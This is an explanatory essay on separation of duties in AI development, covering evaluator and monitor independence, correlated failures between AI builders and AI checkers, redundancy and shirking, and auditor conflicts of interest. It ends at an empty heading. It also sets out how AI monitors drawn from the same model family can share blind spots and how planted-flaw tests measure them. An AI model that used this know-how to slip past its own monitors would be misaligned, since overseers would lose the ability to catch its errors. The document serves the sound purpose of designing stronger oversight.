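# Separation of duties in AI development and oversight

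## What is separation of duties, and which roles in AI does it keep apart?

Separation of duties, which accountants also call segregation of duties, means dividing a task so that no single party can carry it out, check it and approve it. In the usual example, one clerk in a company's accounts office enters a supplier's name, bank details and the payment amount, and a second person must compare the entry with the invoice and approve it before the company pays. A clerk who wants to pay an invented supplier must then fool or recruit a colleague, and there is a fair chance that somebody will notice a mistake such as an extra zero. Accountants have worked this way for centuries, and designers of computer systems took up the idea in the 1970s.

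In artificial intelligence (AI), the duties are training a model, testing it, deciding whether to release it, deploying it, and monitoring it in use. One company can perform all of them. AI models now do part of several of these jobs, so one model may write software that another model from the same developer inspects.

### From the ledger to the computer

Bookkeepers divide a transaction by the kind of power each person has over it. US federal managers follow *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a handbook from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits public spending for Congress. Under the May 2025 edition, they consider separating authority over an operation, custody of the assets and the accounting for them. Separating custody from accounting helps prevent a storekeeper, for example, from taking a crate home and altering the stock book to hide the theft. GAO acknowledges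 that two employees who collude can defeat the arrangement, and that an office with too few staff may be unable to divide the work, in which case its managers have to design some other control.

Banks call their version maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle, in which one person makes a transaction and another confirms it. The Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) gave bank supervisors around the world the broader rule of separating duties, along with a warning against giving staff conflicting responsibilities.

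The classic statement of the idea for computers is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. Under one of them, "separation of privilege", a lock is safer if it needs two keys instead of one. Different people, organisations or programs can then look after the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one may still be sound, but somebody should look at it carefully.

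In 1987 David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the bookkeepers' rule and the computer scientists' rule together. Military thinking about computer security centred on secrecy, but Clark and Wilson argued that most businesses care more about whether their records are accurate. *Commercial Security*, a short summary of their argument, explains that a company can check this by counting the stock in its warehouse or the money it holds and comparing the result with the figures in the computer. The company protects those figures by letting no one person carry out a whole function alone. Clark and Wilson added that whoever certifies a program as fit to handle the records may not also run it on them, a rule with an obvious bearing on AI. Their paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, which produced NIST's *Report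 of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

People discover many of a model's tendencies only by testing for them, so whoever chooses the tests has a good deal of power.

### What makes a checker independent

Dividing the work achieves little if the second person answers to the first. Engineers who build software for spacecraft and weapons have thought about this problem for decades as part of verification and validation. Verification checks whether the software matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job people need it to do. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines what makes this checking independent. The definitions below come from the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005). The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

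Technical independence requires checkers who did not develop the software. They should work out for themselves what problem the system is meant to solve and how it solves it, and they use their own tests and analysis tools. They may share a developer's tool, such as a compiler or flight simulator, if a separate one would cost too much, but they must first test it for errors that could hide errors in the software.

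Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the checking. It decides which parts of the system to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue. It sends its findings to the developers and the managers at the same time, without letting the developers approve or soften them first.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise the developers can threaten to take the money away, or do so when a deadline is close.

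A checker can have one kind of independence and lack another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of an early-1990s study of the Space Shuttle's software, describes an example at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The centre's safety and quality office had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and took no orders from the Shuttle programme. But it lacked financial independence, because part of the money for its checking came from that programme.

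IEEE sorts the common arrangements into five forms and grades each one:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the main contractor, which builds some or all of the system | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
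| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably ones who did not write the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the same reviews and check that the team follows procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulators and customers generally demand the classical form when a software failure could kill people. The US Navy used it for the Trident submarine programme, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it.

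IEEE rates the checkers' financial independence in the modified form as rigorous because the programme sets aside a separate budget for them. The National Academies committee was more critical, pointing out that these checkers get both their direction and their funding from the same organisation as the developers. The committee's view seems better, since whoever sets the budget can cut it the following year.

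Distance from the developers can also slow checking down, though. The US Air Force told the committee that independent checkers had caught errors everyone else would have missed, and that the presence of a capable team was enough to make developers more careful. But it had also found that the further the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could act on them. Outside checkers also have to learn a system that internal checkers already know, and an AI company that is about to release a model may give them very little time.

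### The five roles in AI

Five roles matter for an AI model. The builder trains or changes it. The evaluator tests it and reports what it can do and how it behaves. The monitor watches it in use and flags bad behaviour. The user puts it to work and gains from what it produces. The approver decides whether training may continue and whether the model may be released to staff or the public. These roles still fit the bookkeepers' categories because the approver has authority, the builder and the user handle the asset, and the evaluator and the monitor keep the record.

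AI systems can fill some of these roles themselves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a shorter list from software security, in which a builder creates a system, a defender protects it and a breaker attacks it to find its flaws. Ghanem worries that one model family (models that share a developer, a base model or much of their training) increasingly does all three. AI is clearly useful for this work. In the 2025 final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and produced acceptable repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code. The average cost was about $152 a task. A sensible rule therefore has to settle which AI systems may check which, rather than just keep AI out of the checking jobs.

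Suppose a lab trains a large model and fills every role itself. The research team is the builder. Halfway through training, colleagues at the lab act as the evaluator, testing a snapshot of the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. The research team's managers set the evaluator's deadline. An executive reads the evaluator's report and lets the training continue. When it ends, the same executive allows staff to use the model for writing code, including code for the next model, months before any customer sees it. This internal deployment makes the lab the model's user as well as its builder. A security team watches the sessions with the help of an AI monitor, which the lab made from an earlier version of the same model. The executive who decides whether to release the model is also responsible for the company's revenue, and all the evidence for the decision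 comes from people the company pays.

This lab has divided its duties fairly well among individuals. The testers did not train the model, and the executive neither trained nor tested it. But the company holds all five roles, and nobody outside it could tell whether the evaluators had found something alarming and been overruled. Its evaluation is internal at best on the IEEE scale.

If the lab gives a government institute and a private testing firm access to the finished model for a few weeks before release, they join the lab's own staff as evaluators. After release, customers become users, and a large customer may also monitor what the model does on that customer's computers. The lab remains the builder and approver, and during the months of internal deployment it is also the only user and monitor.

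How much outside testers add depends on conditions like those IEEE sets out. If the lab picks the version they see and the questions they may ask, or reads their report before anyone else, the testers lack managerial independence. If the lab pays the testing firm and can decline to hire it again, the firm's financial independence is doubtful, even if its staff are honest. The approver's role would move outside the lab only if another body, such as a regulator, could refuse the release.

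### Conflicts of interest and shared blind spots

There are two reasons to have someone other than the builder check the work. The builder may have a stake in the result, or may be unable to see the fault, in which case a checker who thinks the same way will miss it too.

Barings Bank is the textbook case of the first. Its trader Nick Leeson ran the dealing desk in Singapore and also controlled the back office, which kept the records of the trades. He used the back office to hide his trading losses until the bank collapsed in 1995. The standard remedy is to put someone else in charge of the back office, with a different boss and a bonus that does not depend on the trades. But if both offices had valued the trades with the same faulty formula, the new back office would have confirmed the wrong figure even though it had no reason to lie.

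Something similar happened in a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places. The outcome resembles collusion, the weakness that GAO warns about, but the programmers had not agreed to anything and did not stand to gain from a shared failure, so an investigator looking for a motive would find none.

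Ghanem argues that AI makes this second problem worse, and that the usual tests of independence do not catch it. A software company and the outside firm that checks its code could have separate staff, management and money, and so pass all three of the IEEE tests, but still license the same AI model, the company to write code and the firm to inspect it. The model tends to treat the patterns it writes as normal, so the inspection is likely to miss the flaws that the model introduced. Changing vendors helps only partly, because rival developers train their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 programs from nine leading models, which found that at least 62 per cent of the programs had vulnerabilities and that the models made broadly the same errors.

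The criticism of IEEE 1012 is a little too strong, at least for the 2004 text. In that version, IEEE warned that internal checkers may miss an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers. A model that both parties license is arguably a shared tool, which the checkers would have to test before relying on it. But the same passage exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, which could include a popular commercial model.

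The size of the effect remains uncertain. Researchers have measured shared errors between pairs of AI-written programs, and between models and the models that judge them. Nobody has yet measured them across building, defending and attacking together, and Ghanem presents that wider claim as a hypothesis. He proposes testing it by comparing how often both parties miss a flaw with how often they would if they failed independently.

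Removing a blind spot doesn't remove a conflict of interest either. A lab could check its model's code with a tool that shares nothing with the model, such as a program that proves mathematically that certain faults are absent. That would deal with the blind spot for those faults, but if the tool's reports go only to the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, the conflict of interest remains.

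A human checker can lose independence too. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view of the code is no longer an independent check. The same thing happens in an accounts office when a second clerk sees a trusted colleague's initials on a form and signs it without opening the invoice.

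## How much protection does a second check add when both checks fail on the same cases?

Suppose a programmer gets one task in ten wrong and a reviewer misses one error in ten. If the reviewer is as good at spotting this programmer's errors as at spotting errors in general, we can multiply the two rates, and one task in a hundred will go out with an error. But if the tasks that confuse the programmer also confuse the reviewer, many more errors will get through, and another reviewer of the same kind would catch few of them.

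### The escape probability

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the mathematics in 1985 for sets of programs written to the same specification, and Ghanem applies their result to a builder and a checker. Call a single piece of work a case, x. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder makes an error on case x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses that error. The chance that an error escapes on that case is then b(x) × t(x). Averaging over all the cases the pair will meet, in the proportions in which they occur, gives the escape probability:

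P(escape) = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average, so E[b] × E[t] is the simple multiplication from the reviewer example. The covariance, Cov(b, t), corrects that product. It is positive if the builder and the checker tend to do badly on the same cases, negative if the checker tends to do better where the builder does worse, and zero if there is no tendency either way.

Eckhardt and Lee recognized that the covariance is usually positive, even if the two parties have never met, because some cases are hard for everybody. If neither the builder's error rate nor the checker's falls as cases get harder, then both rates change by zero or more between an easier case and a harder one, and the product of the two changes is never negative. The covariance is half the average of that product over all pairs of cases, so it can't be negative either. It is zero only in unusual situations,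 such as when a checker misses the same share of errors on easy and hard cases.

The derivation assumes that the builder and the checker fail independently on any given case. Two people who find a task equally hard may still make mistakes at different points in it, but two copies of one AI model could well make them at the same point. The true escape rate would then be higher than the formula gives.

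### A worked example

Suppose 90 per cent of cases are easy and 10 per cent are hard. The builder and the checker each fail on 2 per cent of the easy cases and 82 per cent of the hard ones, so each fails on 10 per cent overall. If their failures were independent across all cases, both would fail on 1 per cent of them. But because both fail more often on hard cases, the rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.76 per cent, even if their failures are independent within each group. Nearly all of these shared failures are on hard cases.

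| Who checks the builder's work | Share of cases that escape |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% |
| One checker with the builder's weaknesses | 6.76% |
| Two checkers with the builder's weaknesses | 5.5% |
| One checker that misses 20% of errors, whatever the case | 2% |
| One checker with the builder's weaknesses and one that misses 20% | 1.35% |

The checker that misses 20 per cent of errors misses twice as many on average as the one it replaces. But because it doesn't share the builder's weaknesses, it cuts the number of errors that get past both builder and checker by more than two-thirds. It would take eight checkers with the builder's weaknesses to do better. A manager who chose between the two checkers by average score would therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

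This checker is weaker only on average, though. All the benefit comes from the hard cases, where it misses 20 per cent of errors and the other checker misses 82 per cent. In practice, such a checker probably has to work differently from the builder, because one that works the same way, however good, tends to have trouble with the same cases.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones would. A checker might miss 11 per cent of errors on easy cases but only 1 per cent on hard ones. Its average miss rate would still be 10 per cent, but with the same builder, errors would escape in only 0.28 per cent of cases. Such checkers may be hard to find, but a tool that tests a program with extreme inputs, which human readers tend to overlook, is a step in that direction.

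### Measuring the overlap with planted flaws

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is the escape rate divided by the rate that independence predicts:

ratio = P(escape) ÷ (P(builder errs) × P(checker misses))

A ratio of 1 means the two checks fail independently, and a ratio above 1 means they tend to fail together. In the worked example, the ratio is 6.76.

To estimate the ratio, a tester gives the builder a set of realistic tasks and counts how many results contain a flaw. The tester then takes other pieces of work, plants flaws from a source other than the builder in some of them, leaves the rest sound, and counts how many of the planted flaws the checker misses. Finally, the checker inspects the builder's flawed work. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the builder's flaws divided by its miss rate on the planted ones. The checker in the example would miss 67.6 per cent of the builder's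 errors but only 10 per cent of flaws spread evenly across the cases.

The ratio depends heavily on where the tester puts the flaws. If they all went into hard cases, the same checker would miss 82 per cent of them and its ratio would fall to about 0.8, which would make a badly correlated checker look better than an independent one. The tester also needs a reliable way to recognise the builder's errors. A tester who relied on a model from the builder's family for this would leave out the errors that both the builder and that model miss.

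Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio, with a margin of error, for each type of flaw, because a checker's failures may be independent of the builder's on memory errors but closely correlated with them on rules about who may log in. He also recommends measuring again whenever either model changes and keeping the planted flaws secret, since anyone who learned them could prepare for them.

The ratio is useful only alongside the escape rate. A checker that approves everything gets a perfect ratio of 1, because it misses all the builder's flaws and all the planted ones.

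*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argues that no experiment can show that programs fail independently when each must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in a million cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case about once in a trillion. At one test a second, it would take more than 30,000 years on average to see this happen. A company can therefore measure whether its checkers share everyday mistakes, but must infer whether they share rare and catastrophic ones.

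### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

The best evidence on shared failures comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer compares the programs' outputs. Each program checks the others. Engineers have used it where a wrong answer could kill people. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

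In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe testing 27 such programs in 1986. Students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program had to work out 241 yes-or-no results from simulated radar readings, and the last result was whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. These tests were different for each program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

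Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. That is about ten times the 127 expected if the programs failed independently, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-research blog The Shape of Code. On two cases, eight programs failed.

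In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so shared teaching probably doesn't explain them. The student with the most experience of this type of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, still had several faults in common with others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict.

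One shared fault came from testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student remembered only one of these possibilities. As a result, one program failed on 231 cases and another failed on 37, all of them among the 231.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory implied, not that it was useless, and had advised anyone planning to trust lives to it to wait for more evidence.

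### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write, run and correct programs. They gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems, which together ran 23 models, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests.

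In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two of the other 21 failed together on 429 cases, about 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio does not show that coding agents are more independent of one another than students were, because a case on which two programs fail counts the same as a case on which ten fail. Comparing programs in pairs is more informative. Among pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same cases. The same was true of 81 of 146 pairs written in different programming languages.

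Most of the failures came from one geometric calculation. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so it needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many of the agents calculated the circle through all three points instead. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is very large, while the smallest enclosing circle is only as wide as the distance between the two outer points.

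Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, using the majority vote in each group as its output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

That overstates how well voting protected against shared mistakes. One very poor program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the experiment, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. Removing that program alone would have cut the average from 387 to about 173. The worst teams still failed on 419 cases, because when two programs in a team make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one.

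### Which differences help

One specification gives only weak support for a general claim. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests, twelve models and five languages. Its prompts made a plain request, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for an unconventional solution. The comparison excluded the two-fifths of programs that failed a few basic tests.

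On ordinary inputs, about 66 per cent of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allows, the figure rose to 72 per cent. Nogueira and colleagues accept that their baseline ignores the fact that some tests are harder than others, which would make failures overlap even if the programs had nothing in common. This makes no difference to anyone who relies on a second check, because an error that escapes because the case was hard for every program does the same damage.

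Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if three programs failed independently, and what share of that improvement the real programs achieved. The share was 27 per cent when all three programs came from the same model and 44 per cent when the models were mixed. Mixing languages raised it from 37 to 44 per cent, while changing the prompt raised it only from 41 to 44 per cent. Using five programs instead of three hardly helped, and when all five came from the same model the share fell to 24 per cent.

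The choice of models therefore matters most, and some combinations are much better than others. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59 per cent of the possible improvement with three programs and 69 per cent with five. A company that asks a model to "think differently" when reviewing its own code uses the weakest of these methods.

No combination, even among the mixed teams, beat GPT-OSS alone, which was fully correct on 98 per cent of the programs that had passed the basic tests. Its partners sometimes outvoted it when it was right. This problem comes more from voting than from checking. If a checker can stop the work by objecting, as the second program on the A310 could, an error gets through only when everyone misses it. This also causes more false alarms, which somebody independent has to settle.

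Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand and found that test results can make programs look more different than they are. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake of using overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. A company that judged the programs' independence only by which tests each one failed could overestimate it.

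The twelve models did not include the largest available, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date. It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. The stronger models in this study had more distinctive failures, but research on models that judge other models' answers suggests the opposite.

Ghanem suggests comparing two models on six things they may share, rather than on vendor: training data, a common ancestor, the method and tests used in training, the surrounding software, the way they check, and the standard they check against. He predicts that measured overlap on these will be a better guide to shared failures than whether the models come from different vendors. He would be wrong if vendor explained most of the variation in those failures. Results so far suggest that using a different model for the second check is worthwhile, but that it doesn't replace measuring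 how often the two models fail on the same cases.

### When the specification is wrong

If a specification omits a dangerous case, a builder who follows it will produce something dangerous, and a checker who checks against the same specification will approve the result. In the formula, b(x) and t(x) are both 1 for that case, and adding a hundred more such checkers would not change either value. If specifications are wrong for 1 per cent of cases, the escape rate cannot fall below 1 per cent.

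This limit applies even to mathematical proof. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that their code meets its specification. Ghanem points out that such a proof cannot establish that the specification is right. He therefore wants a person responsible for the requirement, rather than another checking tool, to decide what the system should do.

Suppose an AI lab defines a model as dangerous only if it can break into a company's network without help. Two teams of evaluators, with separate managers and different methods, could both apply this definition correctly and pass a model that needs only a single hint from a human criminal. The second team's check would not catch the problem because the mistake is in the definition both teams use.

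A vague specification is a little different, because two readers may interpret it differently, and their disagreement can reveal the problem. Ron and colleagues found an example in the 1986 document, which didn't specify which of two angles a program should compare with a limit. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Some programs written with a Gemini model were counted as failures because they used one angle and the reference program used the other. If every program and the reference had used the same angle, nobody would have noticed the gap in the specification.

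Clearer specifications would remove one cause of shared failure but not the others. Ghanem goes a bit too far in treating the clustering of the agents' failures at hard or ambiguous clauses as a sign of trouble with specifications. The most common failure, the wrong circle, was a mistake about a requirement that was clear enough. Knight and Leveson had already corrected their specification after an earlier experiment, and did not think any of the common faults came from it. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems partly because their specifications are precise, and the programs still failed together.

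### Human reviewers

Ghanem expects a human reviewer to be a better safeguard against an AI builder's mistakes than another AI model, even if separately trained programmers make the same mistakes. He accepts that people share blind spots, but argues that this matters little when the builder is a machine, because the protection depends on the covariance between the reviewer's errors and the builder's. He expects that covariance to be lower for a human reviewer because people and models learn in different ways from different material. As evidence, he cites small changes to images that reliably fool image-recognition systems but affect people much less, and only when they have very little time to look.

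The logic is sound, but pictures differ greatly from computer code. Language models learn to program largely from code that people wrote, and the two versions of the missile experiment suggest that they learned some of the same weaknesses. In 1986, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but is unreliable when a computer rounds the numbers. Forty years later, the Gemini programs also had trouble with rounded angles. Human reviewers are probably more independent of an AI builder than a second copy of the same model is, but nobody has shown how much more.

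People can easily lose whatever independence they start with. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose of medicine. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, describes observations in which nurses did more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent.

In most double-checks, the first nurse's findings influenced the second nurse, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that these checks did not significantly reduce errors. The second nurse should work from the doctor's original order and look at the first nurse's result only afterwards. The same routine would suit a person reviewing an AI model's work, who would check the work before looking at another model's verdict.

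### When more checkers mean less care

We have assumed so far that each checker works just as hard whether or not anyone else is checking. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan questioned that assumption after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials rushed to put more guards around nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), he warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

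Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out Sagan's three reasons why adding redundancy can make a system less safe. An extra component can bring down the whole system, as when an additional aircraft engine catches fire, and an extra guard may be working for the terrorists. People also make less effort when they believe somebody else will do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. And they may overcompensate, taking bigger risks because they feel better protected. All three could arise in AI. Each outside tester with access to an unreleased model gives thieves one more place to steal it from. Each tester may also assume that another has covered the difficult areas, and a lab that knows others will test its model may cut its own tests short.

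Two checkers can miss more errors than one if each relaxes because of the other. Suppose a builder errs on 10 per cent of cases and an independent checker misses 20 per cent of the errors, so that errors go undetected in 2 per cent of cases. A second checker, equally careful and independent, would reduce that to 0.4 per cent. But if both relaxed and each began to miss 45 per cent of the errors, the figure would rise to slightly more than 2 per cent, even though the company was paying for a second checker.

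*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, by the nuclear-security researcher Matthew Bunn (2004), shows that Sagan's figures depend heavily on how much guards relax when others are added. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The force is then at its best with two guards and useless with six. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the force improves until it has five guards and then declines only slowly. If the reduction is 5 per cent, the force soon becomes almost perfect as guards are added. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was right.

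He also saw advantages in a large force. It can require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes it harder for a traitor to act, and its guards are less likely to run away if they expect to win. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that shirking wasted effort and increased the danger from infiltrators, while overcompensation did not backfire by itself. But a simulation built on Sagan's assumptions cannot show how strong the effects are in real life. Bunn's more practical suggestion was to use the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage to measure how guards perform in groups of different sizes.

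AI companies could do something similar with planted flaws to see whether a reviewer becomes less careful after a second reviewer joins. They should record each reviewer's results separately. *Lean back or lean in?*, a study of people who work with robots, explains that people are likely to slacken when nobody can trace the result to a particular team member.

 

The risk that *Lean back or lean in?* describes is greatest when two reviewers sign a single joint report. Planted flaws can also keep reviewers alert. Ghanem cites research in which even experts stopped paying attention to a machine that was nearly always right, but paid attention again when its reliability varied. He also proposes a warning sign: if a machine makes mistakes at a known rate and its human reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer has stopped checking.

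## What happens when the company being checked chooses and pays its checker?

Even a checker with no blind spots may write a false report if an honest one would lose it a customer. In most industries that use outside checkers, including accounting, credit rating and food safety, the company being checked chooses and pays the checker. AI companies that hire their own auditors are copying this arrangement, which has a long record in older industries. The best evidence of how it works out comes from western India, where economists changed the arrangement for about half of a group of factories and kept it for the rest.

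### Gujarat's pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

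The court saw the danger in letting plants choose and pay their auditors, and added safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But plants could still shop around, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor get work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

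With the board's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on the 473 plants due for these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random to follow new rules from 2009, while the other 240 stayed under the old rules.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

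Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants emitted more soot and dust from their boilers than the law allowed, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19 per cent. Even some very clean plants got a reading just under the limit, probably because it was cheaper to make up an inconspicuous number than to measure a low one.

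Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5 per cent under the new rules. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it the plant than when the plant had hired it. The drop was therefore not just a result of the new rules attracting more honest firms.

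Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison plants. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of this reduction is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate by up to half, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

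Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties explain why, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 50 per cent over the limit.

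### Which part of the reform worked?

Nobody knows how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, lenient firms would keep getting more work. If a regulator assigned auditors but let the parties negotiate the fee, the fee might not cover the cost of the measurements. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

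Some evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped. Pollution readings in the reformed group's audits jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began, while readings in the other group stayed flat. But the bonus started for everyone in the reformed group at once, so another change at that time could have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 a plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, with academic auditors rechecking the work. Software now makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence them.

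### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, $27 million of it for consulting, according to newspaper figures in The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*. An auditor who upset Enron's managers could therefore cost Andersen the consulting fees as well as the audit fee.

Andersen had seen warning signs. Its auditors had suggested corrections to Enron's 1997 books but treated them as "immaterial", though they came to nearly half of Enron's net income. In February 2001, Andersen staff met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal e-mail quoted by Fox News (2015), the meeting focused on the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, and on how much he was earning from a partnership that did business with Enron. The staff decided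 that Andersen could manage the risk, and estimated that its fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year.

Enron went bankrupt that December. Its 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, and Andersen's collapse put another 28,000 people out of work, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that the fees had made the firm less vigilant, the magazine CFO reported. The Enron case can't prove him wrong, since Andersen might have been just as careless with a client that paid little. The evidence from Gujarat is better because the same auditors reported differently when the incentives changed.

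Andersen recognised the problem in other people's work. When a committee of Enron's board published its own inquiry, Andersen called it "nothing more than a self-review" (Accountancy Age, *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, 2002).

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now hires the auditor and sets its fee. The Act also created a non-profit oversight board, which decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But the company still pays its auditor, and its directors can replace a firm that causes them trouble.

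### Boeing and the aviation regulator

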